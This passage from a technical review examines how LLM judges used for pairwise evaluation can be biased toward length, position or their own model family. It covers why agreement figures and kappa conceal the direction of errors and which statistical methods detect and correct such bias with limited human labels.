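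GPT-4 wrote both the good and the bad answers in Prometheus's training data, so Prometheus can't have learned a simple rule that GPT-4's answers win. It could still have learned GPT-4's idea of a good answer. The prompt for the reference answers specified text that looked like the normal output of "a well-prompted GPT-4", and Prometheus learned to treat those answers as worth a 5. A judge trained this way could mark down an equally good answer in another style.

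The prompts are public, so anyone can check them for such problems. But OpenAI has not published the data behind the preferences of GPT-4, the teacher model.

### Whether a rubric narrows the room for bias

A rubric changes how the judge scores. When Kim and colleagues removed the rubrics from the smaller version of the first Prometheus, its correlation with GPT-4's scores on one benchmark fell from 0.457 to 0.355. Removing the reference answers lowered it about as much, to 0.349, and on a second benchmark lowered the correlation more than removing the rubrics did. These correlations measure closeness to GPT-4, so they can't show whether rubrics make a judge less biased. Prometheus 2 had no reference answers in its tests on human-labelled pairs.

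How much a rubric reduces a judge's bias toward longer answers probably depends on the criterion. If the criterion is whether a child could follow an explanation, extra technical detail should count against an answer, and a judge that rewards it is plainly wrong. If the criterion is thoroughness or depth, the bias can remain and look like correct use of the rubric. Researchers could test for this by giving people and the judge the same criterion and comparing how often each chooses the longer answer, with and without the rubric. The Prometheus papers do not report this comparison.

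For *M-Prometheus*, a later set of judges, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reused the 1,000 rubrics and added training data in other languages, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training brought their 14-billion-parameter judge's rankings of literary translations much closer to people's. The rank correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.48, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o. On RewardBench, a general English benchmark, training lowered the judge's accuracy from 82.4% to 79.7%. Specialised training therefore helps most on the tasks it targets. Adding Claude as a second teacher might weaken the preference for GPT-4's style or create one for Claude's, but the main results do not show whether either happened. Pombal and colleagues warn that their judges may show biases from the training data and should complement human evaluation, not replace it.

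*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on rubrics does not stop a judge from relying on length, position or formatting. It therefore adds a second stage that trains the judge to prefer verdicts that stay the same when these features change. Without this stage, agreement with people on one test set fell from 76.8% to 75.7%. The paper does not report separate results for each bias, so it is unclear how much of this small gain comes from reduced length bias. The preferred verdicts come from a stronger judge model, so the new judge could also learn that model's biases.

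## The case that one agreement figure hides which way a judge errs

An agreement rate measures how often a judge and a person choose the same answer, but not which answer the judge favors when they differ. One judge with 85% agreement may make scattered mistakes that roughly cancel out, while another with the same rate may give all its undeserved wins to a single developer. The error in a win rate depends on which side the mistakes favor.

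### Same agreement, different win rates

Take a set of pairs in which one answer comes from source S and the other from somewhere else, with no ties. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the judge and people both pick S. Let $b$ be the share on which the judge picks S and people pick the other answer, and $c$ the share on which people pick S and the judge doesn't. S's win rate is then $a + b$ according to the judge and $a + c$ according to people, so

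$$\text{agreement} = 1 - (b + c), \qquad \text{error in S's win rate} = b - c$$

"Error" here means a departure from people's verdicts, which may themselves be wrong.

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs and choose S in 500 of them. Two judges each disagree with people on 150 pairs. The even-handed judge favours S in 75 of its disagreements and the other option in 75, while the one-sided judge favours S in all 150.

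| | Even-handed judge | One-sided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose S | 425 | 500 |
| Judge chooses S, people the other | 75 | 150 |
| People choose S, judge the other | 75 | 0 |
| Both choose the other | 425 | 350 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| S's win rate according to the judge | 50% | 65% |

Kappa does not reveal the bias because people split evenly, which makes chance agreement 50% however often the judge picks S. When people don't split evenly, kappa can even be higher for the more biased judge. Suppose people choose S in 700 of the 1,000 pairs and the judge again disagrees on 150. Kappa is 0.64 if the errors fall evenly, but 0.69 if all 150 count against S, because the judge's totals are then closer to an even split and chance agreement is lower. Statisticians have known of such effects for decades, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces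 them to the balance and symmetry of the two raters' totals. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* advises researchers to report a "bias index", $b - c$ in the notation used here, alongside kappa.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, studied a related problem with judges that grade one answer at a time. Suppose a share $x$ of a model's answers break a safety rule. The judge flags a share TPR of those answers (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). It therefore reports a violation rate of

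$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

If two models' true rates differ by $\Delta x$, the rates a judge reports for them differ by $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot \Delta x$, where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the largest TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, because it best preserves the differences between models. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the answers were violations. One judge was right on 85% of the answers and had a J of 0.61. Another was right on 90% but had a J of 0.49, because it missed many more of the violations. Choosing by accuracy would have picked the second judge, which was worse for comparing models.

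Collot and colleagues exempt pairwise comparison from this criticism because, they say, its labels are balanced. That is true when verdicts are recorded as "first" and "second" and the order is random. It may not be true when verdicts are recorded by source or length, since people may choose S, or the longer answer, far more or less than half the time. If people pick S in only 8% of pairs, a judge that never picks S agrees with them in 92%.

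Youden's J doesn't distinguish the two judges in the table either. It is 0.70 for both (0.85 − 0.15 for the even-handed judge and 1.00 − 0.30 for the one-sided one). The formula assumes that a judge makes the same errors on every model, but a judge that favours S does not.

When a judge's errors are uniform, they do little harm to a ranking. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 13 judges marked nine models' trivia answers as correct or incorrect. After correction for chance, the small model Mistral 7B agreed with people much less than the best judges did. But it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, because its bias was fairly consistent from model to model. Pairwise comparison rules out a uniform bias of this kind, because every undeserved win for one source is an undeserved loss for another, and the errors add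 up to zero across all sources. An evaluator therefore has to compute $b - c$ for each source separately.

### Real judges with similar agreement and different favourites

The MT-Bench tests by Zheng and colleagues offer a real example of the pattern in the invented table. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 both agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, but GPT-4 raised its own win rate by 10% and Claude-v1 raised its own by 25%.

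*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this on current models. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems, and a visitor had already voted on each pair. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic, agreed with the visitors to a similar degree, with kappas of 0.22 and 0.27. But Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems 7 points higher than the visitors did, and Haiku scored them 10 points lower (counting a tie as half a win).

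Han and Kim also checked whether the judges' rankings of the nine systems would have revealed their leanings. For all five judges, the match with the visitors' ranking was within the range that purely random disagreement would produce. Nine systems are too few for a ranking to show the difference, and the leanings appeared only when Han and Kim broke the scores down by developer.

Their results also show why the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number once an evaluator has many verdicts. Random errors average out, but errors that favour one side do not. Of the 23 matchups in which visitors had a clear preference, Haiku reliably picked the visitors' winner in 22 with just 25 verdicts per matchup, despite its low kappa. Sonnet failed to do so in 6, even with the largest samples of up to 100 verdicts. The kappas are low partly because a single visitor's vote is a noisy measure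 of what people in general prefer.

### A test that uses the direction of the errors

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the pairs on which the two raters disagree. If a judge favours S no more than people do, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let $B$ be the number of pairs that only the judge gives to S, and $C$ the number that only people give to S. The test statistic is

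$$\chi^2 = \frac{(B - C)^2}{B + C}$$

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The value is 0 for the even-handed judge in the table and 150 for the one-sided judge.

With few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. Suppose an evaluator has 100 labelled pairs and 15 disagreements. If 12 favour S and 3 don't, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 3.5%, which is usually taken as evidence of bias. For a split of 11 to 4 it is about 12%, so the evaluator could easily miss a seven-point error in the win rate.

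*Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study of ways to reduce bias, uses McNemar's test to check whether changing the prompt makes a judge right more often on 400 MT-Bench pairs. It estimates that detecting an improvement requires 40 to 50 pairs on which only one of the prompts gives the correct verdict. A similar calculation applies to the direction of errors. At 85% agreement, 300 labelled pairs contain about 45 disagreements. If about 70% of those favour the same side, the win rate is off by six points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

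An evaluator who runs the test for every source, category and length band should expect about one false alarm in 20 tests and correct for it. But running it only on the whole set can miss large biases that cancel out. Suppose the 1,000 pairs consist of 500 writing questions and 500 coding questions:

| | Writing | Coding | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses S, people the other | 75 | 0 | 75 |
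| People choose S, judge the other | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| S's win rate according to people | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| S's win rate according to the judge | 65% | 35% | 50% |

The totals match those of the even-handed judge, so agreement, kappa, the overall win rate and McNemar's test are all the same. A company choosing a coding model would still get a win rate for S that is 15 points too low. Agreement is 85% in both categories, so the bias shows only in the direction of the errors within each category.

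### How many labels it takes

A small group of labels barely affects overall agreement. Suppose an evaluator has 300 labels, 285 for common kinds of question and 15 for a rare kind. If the judge matches people on 248 of the 285 and 7 of the 15, its overall agreement is 255 out of 300, or 85%, even though it does no better than chance on the rare kind. An evaluator who looked at those 15 labels would see a problem but couldn't tell how large it was, since the judge's true agreement there could be anywhere from about 21% to 73%.

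MT-Bench is larger, but its subgroups are also small. Its overall agreement figure for the opening questions uses 859 votes without ties, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If those votes were spread evenly over the eight categories, each category would have about 107 votes and a margin of 6.8 points. The six models form 15 matchups, so each combination of category and matchup would have only about seven votes. If a judge matches people on six of those seven, its true agreement could be from about 42% to nearly 100%.

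These margins are too narrow because they treat every vote as independent. The votes cover only 80 questions, ten in each category, and several people often voted on the same pair of answers. If GPT-4 misreads one coding question, all the votes on it may count as disagreements, so another set of ten coding questions might give quite a different result.

Comparing two groups takes more labels than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% agreement in one group and 75% in another, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 250 labels in each group. Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% takes about 900 in each. Eight categories with 250 labels each would need 2,000 labels, and would show only the larger differences.

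Many validation sets are far smaller. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI models, checks its judge against six people on 90 responses. The judge decides whether a response breaks a given rule, rather than comparing two responses. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With 90 responses, the margin of error is about seven points, so the two figures are statistically indistinguishable.

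### Agreement, kappa and repeatability in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest recent study of such figures, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They found that raw agreement, repeatability and a good result on one benchmark are each unreliable guides to a judge's quality.

Their most prominent finding is that agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, show roughly how much. With three equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. With two, kappa would be twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.70. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* reports this formula next to ordinary kappa. A kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of about 69%,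 which is impossible if the labels are balanced.

Ties probably explain most of the remaining gap, since they seem to count toward the kappas but not toward the agreement rates. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had 66% agreement with ties included. With chance agreement of one third, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, well within the range that Norman and colleagues report for their judges. RewardBench supports the same explanation. It has no tied labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement there should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. So for this judge on MT-Bench, roughly 15 points of the 34-point gap come from correcting for chance and roughly 19 from the treatment of ties.

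The evidence on repeatability is stronger. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons three to five times and measured how consistently each judge repeated its verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, the two highest scores on MT-Bench. These two judges also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192 and 0.125.

Norman and colleagues define this number as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. By that definition, both values look about twice as large as they should be. Qwen's verdict changed with the order on 18.9% of pairs, so without ties, the share would be only about 9.5 points from one half even if every change favoured the same position. The reported numbers are probably closer to the share of pairs that the judge decided by position. They still support the main point, since a judge that always picks the first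 answer is perfectly repeatable.

Repeating a run removes random variation but not bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* notes that a preference for the first answer can survive a majority vote over repeated runs. In its tests, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a setting that allows random variation, but different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. The choice of judge may therefore matter more than the randomness of any one judge.

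Position bias can also become a bias toward a source if the evaluator doesn't vary the order of the answers. If one source's answers always come first, a judge that prefers the first answer will give that source extra wins.

The third finding is that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th out of 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. That is a drop of 15 places, which matches the paper's text and full table of ranks, although the abstract gives 14.

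Some of these changes in rank mean little because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that a tiny difference could move a judge several places. Llama's change, however, reflects a large difference in accuracy. On MT-Bench without ties, it agreed with people on 84.1% of pairs, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.8%. On JudgeBench, Llama was right on 66.4% and Opus on 95.6%. Someone who saw only the MT-Bench figures would have no reason to prefer Opus for checking factual or mathematical answers.

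### How far high agreement limits the damage

Defenders of the human-level standard can point out that the same algebra limits how biased a judge can be. The difference between $b$ and $c$ is never larger than their sum, so the error in a win rate can't exceed the disagreement rate. S's win rate can be at most 15 points too high or too low at 85% agreement, and at most 5 points at 95%. If people prefer S in 80% of pairs, a judge with 85% agreement will still prefer S in at least 65%.

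Readers can use this limit to check published results for mistakes. Thakur and colleagues write that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give scores more than 10 points away from those people gave. The limit rules this out on a single set of answers, so their agreement figures probably average over several models.

But the limit is loose for the comparisons that evaluators care about most. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that at an agreement rate of $r$, a model's score can be off by as much as $1 - r$ in either direction. Since one model's score might be too high by that much and another's too low, a judge can, without further assumptions, rank two models reliably only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1 - r)$, which is 30 points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and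 colleagues calculate that guaranteeing a correct ranking would take more than 99% agreement for every model.

A ranking can plausibly go badly wrong when a judge shares mistakes with the models it marks. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right 84% of the time, and the models are right wherever the judge is. A model with 90% correct answers matches the judge on 94% of questions, the 84% both get right and the 10% both get wrong. A better model with 98% correct answers matches it on only 86%, because they share just 2% of wrong answers. The judge therefore ranks the worse model higher, even though its marks are accurate on 84% of answers for both models.

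Agreement also tends to be lowest when models are closely matched, which is when the limit matters most. GPT-4 agrees with people about 70% of the time on closely matched MT-Bench models, which leaves room for an error of up to 30 points. Errors that favour each model about equally do little harm, but errors that all favour one model could easily decide the winner.

Dropping ties can remove the limit altogether. Suppose people call 30 out of 100 pairs ties and split the other 70 evenly. A judge matches them on all 70 and awards the 30 ties to S. With ties dropped, the judge's agreement with people is 100%, but it gives S a win rate of 65%, while people give S 50%. The limit holds only if ties are counted in both the agreement rate and the win rate.

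A judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs overall could still disagree with them on every pair in any group that makes up 15% or less of the total.

The limit also applies only to pairs like those in the validation set. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed strongly with people when it was first validated on stories. On new stories by more advanced models, the judge preferred the one from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%). People preferred it only 55.2% of the time. This 43-point gap means the judge agreed with people on at most about 57% of the new comparisons.

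Defenders of the human-level standard can also reply that the labels used to compute agreement are enough to find a bias, provided the researchers recorded the relevant attribute, the group is large enough, and someone makes the comparison. Each MT-Bench model appears in a third of the matchups, or about 286 of the 859 votes if the votes are evenly spread. The margin of error on $b - c$ for one model is then about 4.5 points, before allowing for repeated questions. That would be small enough to detect a ten-point bias toward GPT-4's answers, but the comparison would not explain the bias.

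Researchers don't always test for a bias directly, even when they are worried about it. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal-court judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases partly "to address potential verbosity bias". It reports correlations between the LLM judge's scores and the experts' scores over all 50 cases, ranging from 0.45 to 0.77 on four qualities. An LLM judge that consistently gave long judgments a little extra credit could produce the same correlations. Checking for that bias would mean comparing the gap between the LLM judge's scores and the experts' scores on long judgments with the gap on short ones, and 50 cases would reveal only a large difference.

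## The case for estimating and correcting bias group by group

If human labels show that a judge gives one source 5 points too many, an evaluator can subtract the 5 points and keep using the judge. Researchers who take this view accept that a single agreement figure doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, but they think a biased judge is still useful once someone has measured the bias. How well this works depends mostly on how many labels the measurement needs.

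### A regression of the judge's verdicts

Biases overlap. If one developer's models write longer answers, a judge that favours length will also seem to favour that developer. Logistic regression can separate such effects by estimating them together. Suppose an evaluator has pairs with both a human verdict and a judge's verdict, without ties, and let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer A:

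$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_L L + (\beta_S + \gamma_c)\,S$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $p$ is 50% and positive when $p$ is higher. $H$ is 1 if people preferred A and −1 if they preferred B. $L$ is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words. $S$ is 1 if only A comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

The coefficient $\beta_H$ measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. A value of 1.73 corresponds to 85% agreement when the other terms are zero. $\beta_L$ is the effect of 100 extra words among pairs on which people gave the same verdict, and $\beta_S$ is the extra support the judge gives its own family. $\beta_0$ is any remaining lean toward A, which is position bias if A always comes first. The question's category, $c$, has no separate term because it favours neither A nor B. It can alter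 the size of other effects, though, and $\gamma_c$ is the amount by which family preference is stronger or weaker in that category.

A coefficient of 0.3 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. This raises a probability of 50% to about 57%, but a probability of 80% only to about 84%. The same bias therefore shifts the probability most when it starts near 50%.

Biases can also add up. Suppose $\beta_H$ = 1.73, $\beta_L$ = 0.3, $\beta_S$ = 0.4 and the other terms are zero. If people preferred B, but A is 300 words longer and comes from the judge's family, the log-odds that the judge picks A are −1.73 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.43. The judge then picks A 39% of the time, compared with 15% if the answers were equally long and neither came from its family. To correct the verdicts, the evaluator recalculates the probabilities with $L$ and $S$ set to zero.

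One weakness is that a vote records which answer won but not by how much. If longer winners tend to win by more, $\beta_L$ will reflect some real quality as well as bias. Several votes per pair would reduce this problem. The problem is worse without any human labels, because comparisons alone cannot separate length from quality.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a family of such regressions that include both people and LLM judges as graders in the same model. For pairwise comparison, the regression predicts whether a grader chose the first model listed, based on which two models are competing, who is grading, and the difference in length between the two responses. The effect of length can vary by grader.

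Dubois and colleagues give an example in which the judge has a positive length coefficient, and they conclude that it prefers longer answers regardless of quality. That conclusion is too strong, because the regression doesn't measure answer quality, and a careful person could also have a positive coefficient. The difference between the judge's coefficient and the person's is a better measure of group-wise bias. If the judge's coefficient is 0.4 and the person's is 0.1, the bias is 0.3.

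The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, called a credible interval. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a bias. An evaluator can conclude that a bias is negligible only if the whole interval falls inside a range fixed in advance, and the paper mentions −0.18 to 0.18 as a common choice. A coefficient of 0.18 raises a probability from 50% to 54.5%, so anyone comparing models only a few points apart should choose a narrower range.

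The same approach can estimate the uncertainty in agreement figures. Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from the fitted regression many times and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each simulation. In one example, alpha was below zero but rose substantially when they removed each grader's average leniency. The graders had mostly disagreed by a constant amount, which is easy to correct. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but are not evidence about real judges.

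### Calibration within every group

A regression like this finds only the biases the evaluator thought to include, and it assumes each one adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proposes a more flexible correction, CallM, based on multicalibration.

A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer 80% of the time when the judge puts its chances at 80%, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Multicalibration requires the same within every group. Suppose that when the judge says 80%, people choose the first answer 70% of the time if it is the longer one and 90% of the time if it is the shorter one. If the two groups are equally large, the judge looks calibrated overall. But the paper measures bias as the largest average gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices in any confidence band, and by that measure each group is off by at least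 10 points.

The correction starts from pairs with human verdicts. An algorithm looks for a group and confidence band where the average gap is too large, and shifts the judge's confidence there to close it. In the example, it would lower 80% to 70% for longer first answers and raise it to 90% for shorter ones. Each shift may create a gap in an overlapping group, such as answers from one model family, so the algorithm repeats the process until every remaining gap is small. New pairs then get the same adjustments, and a verdict changes if an adjustment moves the judge's confidence across 50%.

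CallM searches for groups of comparisons where the judge goes wrong, so it doesn't need a list of groups in advance. The search uses the judge's confidence and between 4 and 32 numbers that summarise how the two answers differ, taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. An evaluator who suspects a particular bias can also add a label for the group it affects.

The main tests used Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five datasets: 709 pairs from MT-Bench, about 3,000 from RewardBench, 10,200 and 53,800 from two collections of user votes, and 73,900 from PKU, a set of safety-related questions. On PKU, the answer people chose as more helpful counted as the correct verdict. The researchers fitted the correction on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping all pairs with the same question in the same part.

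The median fall in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other methods for reducing bias achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. The error score tracks the gap between confidence and human choices across a group's pairs, not how many points a win rate is off by.

Some of the improvement probably comes from fixing general overconfidence. On the set of 53,800 votes, the uncorrected judge had almost the same error for position, length and family (16.1%, 16.2% and 16.1%), as one would expect if it were too confident everywhere. A single adjustment to all its confidences, without groups, reduced its log loss on that set from 0.76 to 0.64, while CallM reached 0.60. (Log loss measures how well the probabilities predict people's choices, and lower is better.) CallM also had lower group errors than this kind of adjustment in all 14 combinations of dataset and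 bias, and its error for length was at least 27% lower. Correcting by group therefore helps, but by less than the median reductions suggest.

### The remaining error on small and large datasets

The size of the dataset made a large difference:

| | Uncorrected | CallM | CallM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (709 pairs), position | 15.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| MT-Bench, length | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |
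| MT-Bench, family | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| PKU (73,900 pairs), position | 12.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| PKU, length | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

Naming the groups halved the remaining length error on PKU and reduced it by about 32% on average across the five datasets. It also lowered position error on all five but made little difference to family error, perhaps because the numerical summary already identified the model family with about 98% accuracy.

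The MT-Bench results are hard to interpret because each test used only about 142 pairs, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would score well above zero. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also reports errors in units of chance variation and treats 4.71 as the threshold for strong evidence of miscalibration. On that scale, the judge's score for length on MT-Bench was 2.9 before correction and 2.2 after, so these data can't establish that there was a bias or that CallM removed it. On PKU, the score fell from 32.9 to 7.7, and to 3.9 when the groups were named. CallM learned from about 59,000 labelled pairs on PKU, but an evaluator with a few hundred labels is in much the same position as on MT-Bench.

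The correction also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on PKU. Because CallM uses so many labels and a summary of both texts, it is probably learning what people prefer as well as correcting the judge's biases. If so, it is partly a new judge, and evaluators would need to validate it separately.

According to the paper, CallM may miss a bias if the numerical summary doesn't capture the pattern of errors, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. For a named group, the bound on the remaining bias is about four times looser if the group makes up 1% of pairs than if it makes up 16%. CallM corrects only group-wise bias and does not identify its causes. Because it fits the judge to people's votes, it will reproduce any bias those people have.

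### How many labels a judge can save

The simplest way to correct a win rate is to subtract the judge's estimated bias. Suppose a judge gives source S a win rate of 58% on 10,000 pairs. On a random sample of 200 pairs with human labels, the judge gives S 60% and people give it 55%. The judge overstates S's win rate by 5 points on the sample, so the corrected win rate is 53%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It corrects the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts, so it doesn't make those verdicts better training labels.

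The correction has its own margin of error. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of the sample, the margin is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for the 200 labels without the judge. Using the judge therefore narrows the margin about as much as adding 125 labels would. The main practical obstacle to correcting group by group is that the margin is much wider within each group. If the 200 labels were split evenly over eight categories, each category would have 25, and the margin for each correction would be about 15 points.

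Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels such methods can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. However many verdicts the judge provides, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the judge is right no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. The proof assumes that each verdict has two possible values, that the judge is right at least half the time, that the evaluator labels randomly chosen items, and that the corrected estimate is right on average.

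The condition for the factor of two doesn't hold when two models are evenly matched, because each model's score is its 50% win rate and the judge's agreement is usually higher. But the general formula still applies and gives similar results. If wins and errors are evenly split, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. At 85% agreement, 200 labels can give the precision of at most 392. At 70%, roughly GPT-4's rate for closely matched models on MT-Bench, the limit is 238, so judges save the fewest labels on the comparisons that are hardest to settle.

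Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4 as a judge of the six MT-Bench models and found that it was below two for every model. On MMLU, it was often well below two and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in theory save up to three quarters of the labels, so strong current judges may save far more when they evaluate small models. They can also save more on tasks that are easier to check than to do.

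A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If people prefer S in 90% of pairs, a judge that picks S at random 90% of the time agrees with them on 82% of pairs on average. Its win rate for S is also correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which pairs S won, so they can't replace any human labels.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a method that can introduce a small bias but stops a handful of unusual labels from pulling the estimate far off. They estimate how often a model's answers fail a test, together with the judge's true and false positive rates, and restrict those two rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. Their basic method reduced mean squared error by up to 9%. A version with separate error rates for different levels of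 judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 43% more labels, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. These results are for pass-or-fail verdicts on single answers, not for pairwise comparisons.

### Reusing labels and choosing what to label

An evaluator could save more by measuring a judge's errors on older models and applying the correction to new ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this with feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy was still high.

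Jain and colleagues fitted a regression in which each judge has fixed rates of accepting valid comments and rejecting invalid ones. They had human labels for six models' comments and used them to constrain those rates. Without labels, the estimated share of valid comments was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With one model's labels, the regression matched the best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges did and was off by at most 2.8 points. With five models' labels, the error fell to 1.2 points.

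The paper calls this a twofold improvement over voting, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 1.2 points is an average over six tests, each on the one model left when the other five are labelled, whereas the 2.8 points is the largest error among six models. A more telling comparison is with guessing, without any judges, that each model would match the average of the other five. That guess would have been wrong by about 2.3 points on average, so using the 14 judges roughly halved the error.

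The labels also took a lot of work. Annotating the five models the team added took an estimated 200 person-hours, and five labelled sets contain about 5,000 comments. The regression also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which would not hold for a judge that favours models from its own family.

Choosing more carefully which items people label can reduce the cost. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that give scores. The method draws 20 random subsets and uses several other language models as stand-ins for people. People then label the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. Compared with random choice, this lowered the error in the judge's estimated reliability by 18.7% on average and reduced the labels needed by 32.5%. On a medical dataset, Unell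 and colleagues estimate a saving of $1,041.67. But the method estimates overall reliability, and a subset that represents the whole dataset well may contain very few items from a rare group. Correcting the judge's bias on that group would require labelling extra items from it.

Jain and colleagues suggest labelling the items on which judges disagree most. This would miss mistakes that all judges share. In their data, the 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments, so selecting by disagreement would never have sent those comments to a person.

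### Close pairs that become ties

Many evaluators tell the judge to ignore the feature that biases it instead of measuring the bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied the side effects of such instructions, using answers with citations and source labels. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference.

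The researchers then tested 100 pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but a necessary step in the reasoning was missing or weakened in the answer with citations. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in 71.5% of comparisons and called the other 28.5% ties. DeepSeek called 21% ties. Under the strictest prompt, a stress test that required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time.

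An evaluator could easily overlook this loss because the judges almost never chose the worse answer, and when one answer was plainly wrong, they picked the correct one at least 93% of the time. The effect on a win rate depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 would give the complete answers a win rate of about 51% if ties count as half a win. If ties are excluded, the win rate would be close to 100%, but would be based on about 2% of the comparisons.

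Ties are sometimes the right verdict. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of another 100 pairs with smaller differences, and the judges called ties about as often under the same intermediate prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ties separately for pairs people consider equal and pairs where they see a difference.

Removing a bias doesn't have to hide such differences. CallM chooses a winner for every pair, and its accuracy rose on all five datasets, which contained only pairs with a human winner. Zhao and colleagues also tested a fix that needs no human labels. One call to the model removes the citations and records how complete the reasoning is, and a second call compares the two records. This raised the share of correct choices on the moderate pairs to between 96.5% and 100%, at more than five times the price of a single call. But the first call also records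 any missing support, so much of the judging may already happen there.

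## What checking individual decisions can and cannot show

Subtracting a judge's estimated bias from a win rate does not correct any individual verdict. Some evaluators prefer to read the decisions themselves, including the question, both answers, the verdict and the judge's reasons. This is slow, but it can reveal mistakes that an agreement figure does not show, including errors in the judge's reasons for a correct verdict.

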